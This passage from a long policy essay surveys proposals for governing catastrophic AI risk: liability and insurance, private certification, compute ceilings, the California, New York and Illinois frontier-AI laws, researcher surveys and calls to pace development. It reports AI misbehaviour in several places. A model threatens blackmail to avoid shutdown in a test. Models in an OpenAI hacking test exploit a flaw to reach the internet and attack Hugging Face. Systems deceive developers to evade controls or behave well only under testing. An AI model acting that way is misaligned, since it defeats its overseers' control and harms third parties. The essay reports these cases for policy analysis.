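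Both schemes would give enormous sums to a few plaintiffs. Hanson later added that some of the money should go to a much broader group than the victims. His post also quotes Yudkowsky, who could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

### Where liability fails

Near-miss damages are useless if the first serious accident kills everyone. Weil's formula gives a developer no credit for reducing small accidents unless the catastrophic risk also falls, but a developer that eliminates small accidents altogether pays no punitive damages, however much catastrophic risk remains, because there are no plaintiffs. The same would happen, without any action by the developer, if an AI system hid its aims until it could win. Weil concedes that no policy short of a ban can deal with a system that looks safe to everyone and then kills them, which won't reassure people who think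 this is the most likely way for AI to go wrong. He says that expecting a policy to handle such a case is "asking too much of policy".

Bankruptcy is a more immediate problem, as Ball also argues. Weil and Hanson would both require liability insurance, and Weil would have a regulator set the amount for each system. A company could release the system if an insurer would sell it that much cover at a price it could afford. The requirement would help most with developers who don't believe in the danger, since the insurer would have its own money at stake. The Institute for Law & AI describes insurers as private regulators that promote safety because accidents cost them money. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

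Car insurers can learn from millions of past accidents, but no insurer has data on extinction. Insurers also can't cover enough of the risk. Weil says that existing policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. At $13 million per American life, that covers about a one-in-440,000 chance of killing everyone in the country. In his paper, Weil used a limit of $1 trillion, which would cover about a one-in-4,400 chance. If the danger is 1%, let alone 20%, the punitive damages would bankrupt every developer, and compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

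Some advocates still consider insurance useful. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites nuclear power as a precedent and argues that mandatory cover would direct money into risk modelling and safer design, though it couldn't replace regulation. A LessWrong reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, began from the intuition that his rule was close to a total ban. On reflection, its writer preferred the rule to any likely pause and wanted the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10–100 billion of damage. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), Tsalidis argues on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, for strict liability when the most powerful systems cause a catastrophe. A developer is least able to pay after a catastrophe, so the rule would need Weil's near-miss damages or something like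 them to affect behaviour much.

Liability also requires an identifiable defendant, which Weil thinks is easier to find for AI than for climate change, because a particular AI system harms particular people, while everyone's emissions mix in the atmosphere. If one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, most states let the victim collect full damages from any company that is liable, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

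The main difficulty for victims may be proving what went wrong inside the AI system. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many scholars expect victims to find it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect, and that mainstream theory treats this as a reason for strict liability. He thinks the theory is biased toward strict liability. Strict liability would remove only the need to show fault. The family of someone who died in an engineered epidemic would still have to show that an AI system helped to design the pathogen, and identify that system.

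### Private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that courts should have this job. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns unable to afford insurance, or to get it at any price.

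Ball's main objection concerns misuse. Nobody can sue a phone company because a swindler used its lines, and Ball thinks AI will become an equally basic technology. Liability usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and he asks what harm would be unforeseeable to a company that sells intelligence. But AI companies can watch for misuse in a way phone companies generally can't, and Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards developers should adopt.

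Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose which body to join, or join none. Those that met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. They would presumably still be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, since Ball uses that case as an example of where liability should apply. The protection therefore wouldn't cover the accidents that worry Weil most.

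Ball wants several certifiers because he thinks a single regulator would have the usual faults of a monopoly. He also expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies to put more pressure on a central AI agency than technology firms would, because AI threatens their incomes. Competing certifiers could look for cheaper and better ways to check safety. They could also compete by being lenient, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

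An article in The Dispatch argues that developers will join a private governance scheme only if they fear lawsuits, so supporters of private governance need liability law to remain a serious threat. It also warns that lawmakers who leave AI governance to private bodies will stop learning about it and be less able to act when they need to.

California came close to trying the idea with SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body, designated by the state's attorney general, had certified the model. Another draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered weaker protection. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*,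 the libertarian Reason Foundation gave the plan qualified support as a way to manage risk without heavy-handed regulation, but worried that it could create expectations too early about which rules should exist, and about who would certify that a company was acting in good faith.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the private bodies without the bargain. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone sues a developer, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer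 might still want an audit to impress customers or a jury, but the law gives it much less reason to seek one than Ball's plan would have.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell covered audits. They must meet independence standards and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. SB 813 defines such audits as checks of the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. California thus requires auditors to register even though the audits under SB 813 are optional. Ball hoped that private bodies would compete, and many libertarians dislike occupational licensing because it tends to limit competition.

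### A ceiling on training

Yudkowsky's proposed halt relies on a limit rather than a price. His 2023 article called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The current version, MIRI's draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce the ban, inspectors would need to know which chips are running and for how long, but they wouldn't need to understand the models, so the treaty would gather the chips into monitored facilities.

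The limit would have to fall over time, though, because algorithms keep improving. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold gain, after two years a run at the legal limit could do what takes 25 times as much computation today. Yudkowsky wanted the limit to be lowered over time, and the longer MIRI proposal would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Both measures bring back official judgement, because officials would have to decide how fast to lower the limit and read scientific work to judge what it might lead to. A libertarian who accepted the halt because it resembled a speed limit might reject it on those grounds.

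Ball has other doubts about controlling AI through chips. American export controls began in 2022 as narrow limits on what China could buy. Smuggling and indirect access undermined them, and within about two years the Biden administration had written rules for large data centres around the world. Chips that reported what they were computing could make enforcement easier, but Ball warns they would create a security hole in every machine and might let governments spy on any AI computation. Weil thinks enforcing a ban worldwide would be "extraordinarily difficult", and that liability would be much easier to introduce.

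People with a very high p(doom) see less point in anything milder. At an 80% risk, Soares's payment would exceed $10 million for every American, and punitive damages would also be impossible to pay. Outside testing helps if developers know how to fix the problems it reveals, but Soares thinks they have no idea what they are doing. A purely American rule would leave other countries free to build the same system, which is why Yudkowsky specified "worldwide" when he praised Hanson's scheme. A measure that halved the risk would lower an optimist's estimate from 2% to 1%, but someone who started at 90% would still see a 45% chance of extinction.

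A pessimist can accept all this and still support milder measures. Suppose that a halt would reduce the risk by 80 percentage points but has a 2% chance of happening, while a liability law would reduce it by 5 points and has a 50% chance. Pursuing the halt then reduces the risk by 1.6 points on average and pursuing the law by 2.5, so even a committed pessimist should want the law, and could campaign for both. Declining to support the law makes sense only if it would do almost nothing, or if passing it would persuade politicians that they had solved the problem. Soares endorses steps towards apocalypse insurance even though he doubts that the world can achieve it.

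## Liberals: disclosure, public agencies and enforceable duties

Libertarians who want AI restricted usually want rules that leave officials little discretion. Liberals are more willing to let officials decide, as long as voters can remove the politicians who appoint those officials and the law requires the officials to revisit their decisions. Liberals base their case for regulating AI risk on arguments about markets, learning and consent.

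Markets provide too little safety because a company that spends an extra year testing a model bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. A less careful rival may also take its customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, a Google DeepMind employee doubted that voluntary pauses would spread, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. A rule that binds every company removes the less careful rival's advantage.

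Public bodies can also learn from experience. California's current law on frontier models requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. One reader of a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the first AI laws to be bad, but thought legislators would never write good ones without practice.

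The argument from consent concerns who may impose a risk on everyone else. Soares would want each endangered person to agree or be paid. Liberals generally accept the agreement of a majority, given through elections, instead. The socialist editor Nathan Robinson objected in Current Affairs' *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer* that people are at risk from "institutions over which we have no control". A state law only partly addresses this objection, because most of the people a Californian company might endanger can't vote in California.

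### Why the plan needs time

An agency needs a statute, a budget, staff and some experience before it is much use. As a hypothetical example, suppose it takes eight years to become competent and then halves the remaining danger.

| p(doom) without the agency | When disaster might come | p(doom) with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equally likely in each of the next 20 years | 14% |
| 20% | Only in the next 5 years | 20% |
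| 80% | Equally likely in each of the next 20 years | 56% |
| 80% | Only in the next 5 years | 80% |

The agency does not reduce the risk for people who expect disaster within five years, whatever their p(doom). If the danger is spread over 20 years, the agency lowers the pessimist's p(doom) from 80% to 56% and the moderate's from 20% to 14%. The pessimist gets the larger reduction but will still want something more drastic, while the moderate may think the agency is a good start. The liberal programme therefore suits people who think the danger is moderate and fairly slow to arrive.

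Aaronson made the same point about a Californian bill in *In Support of SB 1047*, written in early September 2024, shortly after he had spent two years at OpenAI. He thought the bill would help most if the dangers emerged gradually, leaving governments time to respond. He wrote that it might seem like "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank" to someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly.

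Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to the Hindustan Times. The toughest state law in force or on the way requires its first outside audits in 2028, so two or three would take place before the decade ends.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill Aaronson defended was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

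- write a safety plan and show the state's attorney general an unredacted copy;
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- answer in court if they failed to take reasonable precautions and their model caused a catastrophe;
- let employees raise safety concerns without retaliation.

The California Legislature's April 2024 draft, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state body to review developers' annual certifications and charge them fees. Wiener removed the division before the final votes, so the bill that reached the governor relied mainly on lawsuits for enforcement. Libertarians who feared a new regulator had less to object to in this version.

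The most serious technical objection was to a clause that would have kept a developer responsible for copies of its model that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further) for less than $10 million. Nick Moran, another of Aaronson's readers, argued that nobody can test every modification, so the bill would effectively stop companies from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Aaronson replied that fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily that the bill would be pointless without the clause. In his view, a company shouldn't publish the weights if it knows that any buyer could strip the safeguards and start a pandemic. His reply justifies the clause when a developer knows of the danger, but a developer could still be unsure how much testing would satisfy a court.

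Another problem, according to a reader called Neil, is that courts would judge a company's precautions partly by what its competitors did, so every company would file much the same safety plan. If the shared plan had a flaw, all of them would fail in the same way.

### Who supported the bill

The bill's three sponsoring organisations had different aims. The Center for AI Safety worries about extinction, Encode Justice is a youth movement, and Economic Security Project Action is a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI widely shared. The progressive group contributed a plan for a public computing cluster, according to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, who drew on anonymous supporters of the bill.

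The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and Zvi Mowshowitz, a libertarian-leaning blogger who writes about AI. Anthropic held back until Wiener revised the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and most venture capitalists opposed it, as did the California Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi.

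OpenAI said it opposed the bill because AI regulation belonged at the federal level. Supporters agreed in principle, but saw almost no chance that Congress would act soon. Pelosi cited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had argued that the bill would wreck open-source AI. Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company with money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned loudly against the bill.

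Each side also had its own poll, and the opponents' poll described the bill in heavily loaded terms. In a poll with fairer wording agreed on by people from both sides, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support in both major parties.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Alexander doubted that anyone really held this view, and blamed wealthy donors such as the venture capitalist Ron Conway. One of his sources offered a kinder interpretation, that Newsom wanted to regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves. Many liberals prefer that approach, but it works badly against terrorists, who won't comply with rules on how they may use a model.

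### Ideology as a predictor

Belief in the danger and ties to the industry explain the positions of Pelosi, Newsom, Musk and Mowshowitz on SB 1047 better than ideology does. Pelosi and Newsom opposed the bill and Musk and Mowshowitz supported it, the reverse of what their ideologies would predict. Musk has worried about AI for years, but his support may not have come only from that worry, because the bill would have bound his competitors as well as his own company, xAI. Pelosi represented San Francisco, home to many technology investors.

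But these are exceptions, and legislators' final votes look more partisan. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32–1 and the final version by 29–9. Its successor, SB 53, passed the Senate 37–0 in May 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) and 29–8 in September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Republicans held nine of the chamber's 40 seats at the final vote on SB 1047 and ten at the final vote on SB 53, so both totals are close to what a party-line vote would produce.

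In Illinois, by contrast, a stricter bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia (2026), a company that sells compliance software. Democrats held 78 House seats, so at least 32 Republicans voted for the bill. They may have done so partly because OpenAI backed it, which meant they didn't have to choose between supporting business and supporting regulation. Party seems to matter more when large companies oppose a bill.

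Democratic leaders remain divided. In September 2026 Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who lead the party in Congress, called for urgent action. But Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to repair the party's relations with the technology industry. The Hindustan Times reports that Conway is paying for it.

### The laws that followed

After the veto Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. New York and Illinois followed.

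| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
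| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped its developer's control.

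Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models it uses internally. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers. The maximum fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large, and a smaller share for the rest.

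SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophes and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee traced that requirement to the recommendations of Newsom's own experts. The final text only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly. That version called for annual safety reviews and fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency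 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the requirements for safety plans and release reports are now identical to California's. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office, funded by charges on developers, that can write further rules. A liberal who cares most about lasting public expertise might consider that a reasonable exchange.

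The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* builds on California's model mainly by adding audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any important departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, so the act gives victims no new claim for damages.

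An earlier Illinois proposal, Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits of frontier developers with child-protection duties for large chatbot companies. SB 315 covers only frontier models.

Lobbying is probably one reason laws were narrowed elsewhere. The Hindustan Times reports that the California and New York laws would have had higher penalties and more liability without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

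### AI ethics and AI safety

All three laws concern catastrophes, so none requires a company to report that its hiring software has rejected thousands of qualified women. Liberals who care most about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions could reasonably conclude that legislators have focused on the wrong problem. People often call these liberals the AI ethics camp and those who worry about catastrophe the AI safety camp.

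Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, describe a bitter quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety camps. Many in the ethics camp consider talk of extinction poorly reasoned hype, or a trick by technology companies to distract from harm their products already do. Many in the safety camp treat present harms as trivial next to extinction. They add that the ethics camp's concerns are those of the contemporary left, while many in the safety camp are closer to techno-libertarians or national-security hawks. That description doesn't fit the surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists, where progressives outnumbered everyone else, so much of the quarrel is among people who vote the same way.

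The main dispute is over politicians' limited attention. They may pass only one AI law in several years, and a law about engineered pandemics may leave no time for one about police use of face recognition. Evidence is also disputed, because an investigator can interview a person whom an algorithm has wronged, whereas the case that AI could cause human extinction depends on predictions about systems that don't exist yet.

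SB 1047 weakened the suspicion that warnings of catastrophe serve the industry, since three of the largest AI companies fought a bill based on those warnings. Alexander thinks the bill showed socialists that people worried about extinction would stand up to big technology companies. The socialist magazine Jacobin presented the fight as "capitalism versus humanity". Robinson had publicly doubted that an AI system would turn on humanity, but he supported the bill because an off switch is a small burden compared with the worst outcomes.

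Alexander also thinks the two camps' concerns have moved closer together. Around 2010, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, runaway superintelligence was the only danger large enough to foresee. More specific dangers have since become apparent, including bioterrorism, war between great powers and extreme inequality, and both camps take some of these seriously.

Arnold and Toner list measures that each camp could support for its own reasons:

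- more AI expertise in government;
- better methods of measuring what AI systems can do;
- independent audits;
- public tracking of incidents;
- disclosure of companies' test results and safety practices;
- clear rules on liability.

The three state laws contain versions of several of these measures, but mainly for catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks a company's plan for preventing bioweapons does not have to check whether the company's model discriminates. SB 53 does reserve seats for labour representatives, ethicists and consumer advocates on a 14-member body that would plan the public computing cluster if the legislature funds it.

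Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, warned after the veto that an alliance with unions and campaigners against disinformation would turn AI safety into another left-wing cause. He said some actors who supported the bill dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and simply disliked AI. Robinson's position suggests that a supporter can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still have a considered reason to support the same law.

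### Can disclosure stop a dangerous model?

None of the three laws lets a state block a model because it is dangerous. A company could comply by publishing a weak safety plan and following it faithfully. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law that the companies covered by SB 53 "are basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025).

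Defenders can answer that the law turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. A company that breaks its own plan, or misleads the public about it, now faces a fine. If it changes the plan substantially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which gives journalists, investors and legislators something to check. But enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague plan is harder to break than a precise one. Illinois's audits only partly reduce this problem, since they test whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its plan is good enough.

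The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap, because OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report what its agents had done. The Hindustan Times explains that the law did not apply because the incident arose in an evaluation phase designed to elicit bad behaviour.

Of the four parts of SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", three require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls, but excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers might run fewer harsh tests if they had to report every bad result to the state. New York and Illinois use the same wording. Even without the exclusion, the attack might not have qualified. Nobody was hurt, the main victim was another company, and the state would have had to show that deceiving OpenAI had materially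 increased the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. The proposal would close the gap even if, as a cynic could say, the company was advertising how powerful its unreleased models were. The request also supports the liberal claim that a modest first law can be improved, although it took a serious incident to prompt the request.

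Wiener, Bores and Didech do not seem to think disclosure is enough either. In September 2026, after the details of the attack came out, they called on the leading laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing AI development, according to the California State Senate.

### State laws, costs and expertise

Businesses complain that every new state law adds different rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. A company can manage the remaining differences, such as deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, by following the strictest rule. Small start-ups have few or no duties under these laws unless they train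 a model above the computing threshold.

Companies have also won some protection from duplicate rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks in place of state requirements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 53 allows this only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Federal preemption would override the state laws even if the federal rules were weaker.

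The complaint about expertise is harder to answer. Incident reports are of little use to an agency that can't tell which ones are serious. California sends its reports to an office best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Arnold and Toner, who favour regulation, warned that even the federal agencies responsible for AI were short of money and knowledgeable staff, and could be "outrun or manipulated by industry".

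New York and Illinois charge developers for administrative costs, so their agencies can hire staff without competing for tax revenue. Illinois also leaves the detailed checking to outside auditors, who must have worked with specialists in frontier model safety. By January 2028, Illinois will need enough auditors with no financial interest in the companies they audit, which may be difficult because those companies employ many of the most knowledgeable people in the field.

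## Apolitical researchers: testing, auditing and pacing

Illinois will soon need auditors who understand frontier models. The specialists who could do that work tend to favour rules that depend on something they can measure. These include capability tests, inspections by outside evaluators, incident reports, and slowdowns that begin when evidence of danger appears.

This preference is partly professional, since people who build tests tend to trust rules based on them. But a measurable trigger also lets people agree on a rule without agreeing on p(doom). Suppose one researcher sees a 2% chance that the next model will be able to design a pandemic virus, and another sees a 50% chance. As long as both trust the test for that ability, they can support a law that stops training if a model has it. The first researcher can accept the law because it will probably cause little disruption, while the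 second thinks it may well be needed.

### How much a test can show

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised "scheming" evaluations, which check whether a model secretly does things its users don't want. It found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair if he shut it down. The researchers had deliberately and repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. People who design such tests reply that the tests show what a model can do in certain circumstances, even if it would rarely do the same in ordinary use. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser at the time, cited the institute's report as proof that evaluators used a flawed method to grab headlines.

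A good result can also mislead. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. About 5% of the models that pass are still dangerous. If dangerous models learn to behave well during tests, so that the test catches only 20% of them, about 17% of the models that pass are dangerous, only slightly less than the 20% before testing.

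Testing can also cause harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* recounts that the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities would therefore also need rules on where companies may run them.

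### What the surveys show

Concern about safety was common among machine-learning researchers before chatbots became popular. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading conferences in the field, and 68% said that AI safety should have a higher priority. Respondents also placed high trust in international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. The sample is useful because respondents were chosen for their publications rather than for worrying about catastrophe, but their support for prioritising safety doesn't show that they wanted legislation.

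The alignment researchers whom AE Studio surveyed in 2024 went much further, with more than 60% agreeing that they currently supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This statement combines two measures and doesn't specify who would impose them, so supporters of a worldwide ban and supporters of voluntary restraint could both agree with it. Berg and colleagues found that these researchers did not think alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI arrived, although most did not expect AGI within five years. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

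Berg and colleagues suspected that these fields were popular because they offer visible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. AE Studio favours neglected approaches, so it had a reason to criticise popular ones. Still, if they are right, researchers' preference for measurable rules may partly reflect which research is easiest to publish.

These researchers did not see safety work as opposed to making AI more capable. They generally rejected the idea that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance AI's capabilities, but they expected their colleagues to accept this idea. Many people who want AI to slow down evidently do not object to working with the most advanced models, or even improving them.

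In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%, but thought there was a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

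The organisers also asked which kinds of work most deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy, corporate advocacy and relations between the United States and China ranked highest, while technical safety research came tenth of 14. Some respondents may have thought that technical work mattered more but already had enough resources. Even so, many leaders of a field usually seen as technical thought that it most needed more political work. The organisers had invited people already worried about existential risk, and one critic complained that the guest list favoured a single intellectual circle, so the median is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

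### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could make the future dramatically better, but a good outcome isn't guaranteed.
2. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.
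3. Society may need the option to buy time for dealing with new risks, improving security and strengthening oversight.
4. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone together.
5. The US government should support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories asked little of government. They didn't request a slowdown, a budget or a deadline, or propose a danger level at which anyone would have to act. They also made no promises on behalf of their employers.

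When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on launch day, it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had supported SB 1047, credits the letter's careful wording for this support. People could sign even if they thought it too early to slow down, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

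The signatories' comments show that people with very different views could accept the wording. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, viemccoy, signed while opposing a stop and promised to fight any permanent one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan. He is as wary of regulators as anyone in this debate, so his signature suggests that people can accept preparing for a slowdown even if they would oppose many ways of carrying it out.

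Nate Soares criticised the statement almost clause by clause. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in that way about its safety. He approved of the second clause, but thought that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity, and that security measures would be useless against an AI system that kept improving itself. Mowshowitz accepted that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

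The US government has since agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help build trust, but each government would still need a way to slow development and to check that the other was slowing down too.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of AI agents working together against targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

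| Step | What he asks of government | What he leaves to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access | Make every frontier company accept them | Admit them voluntarily in the meantime |
| Coordination among democracies | Support for forms of cooperation that are legally difficult | Agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| Global coordination | Negotiate with authoritarian states and verify compliance | Little, beyond complying |

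Amodei explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way. Studying their alignment, he argued, was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. One of RobertM's readers had made much the same objection to early delay. On both arguments, a slowdown becomes more useful as AI becomes more dangerous, but waiting for that point risks acting too late.

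The second step needs government help because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció por miedo* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. An agreement among the largest AI companies to slow down could prevent a disaster, but it could also protect their market position. Outsiders would need access to the companies' evidence to judge which effect it was having.

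The third step has the most serious measurement problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. AI treaties that cover only what each side can observe may likewise miss the research that Amodei most wants to slow.

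### What Anthropic did next

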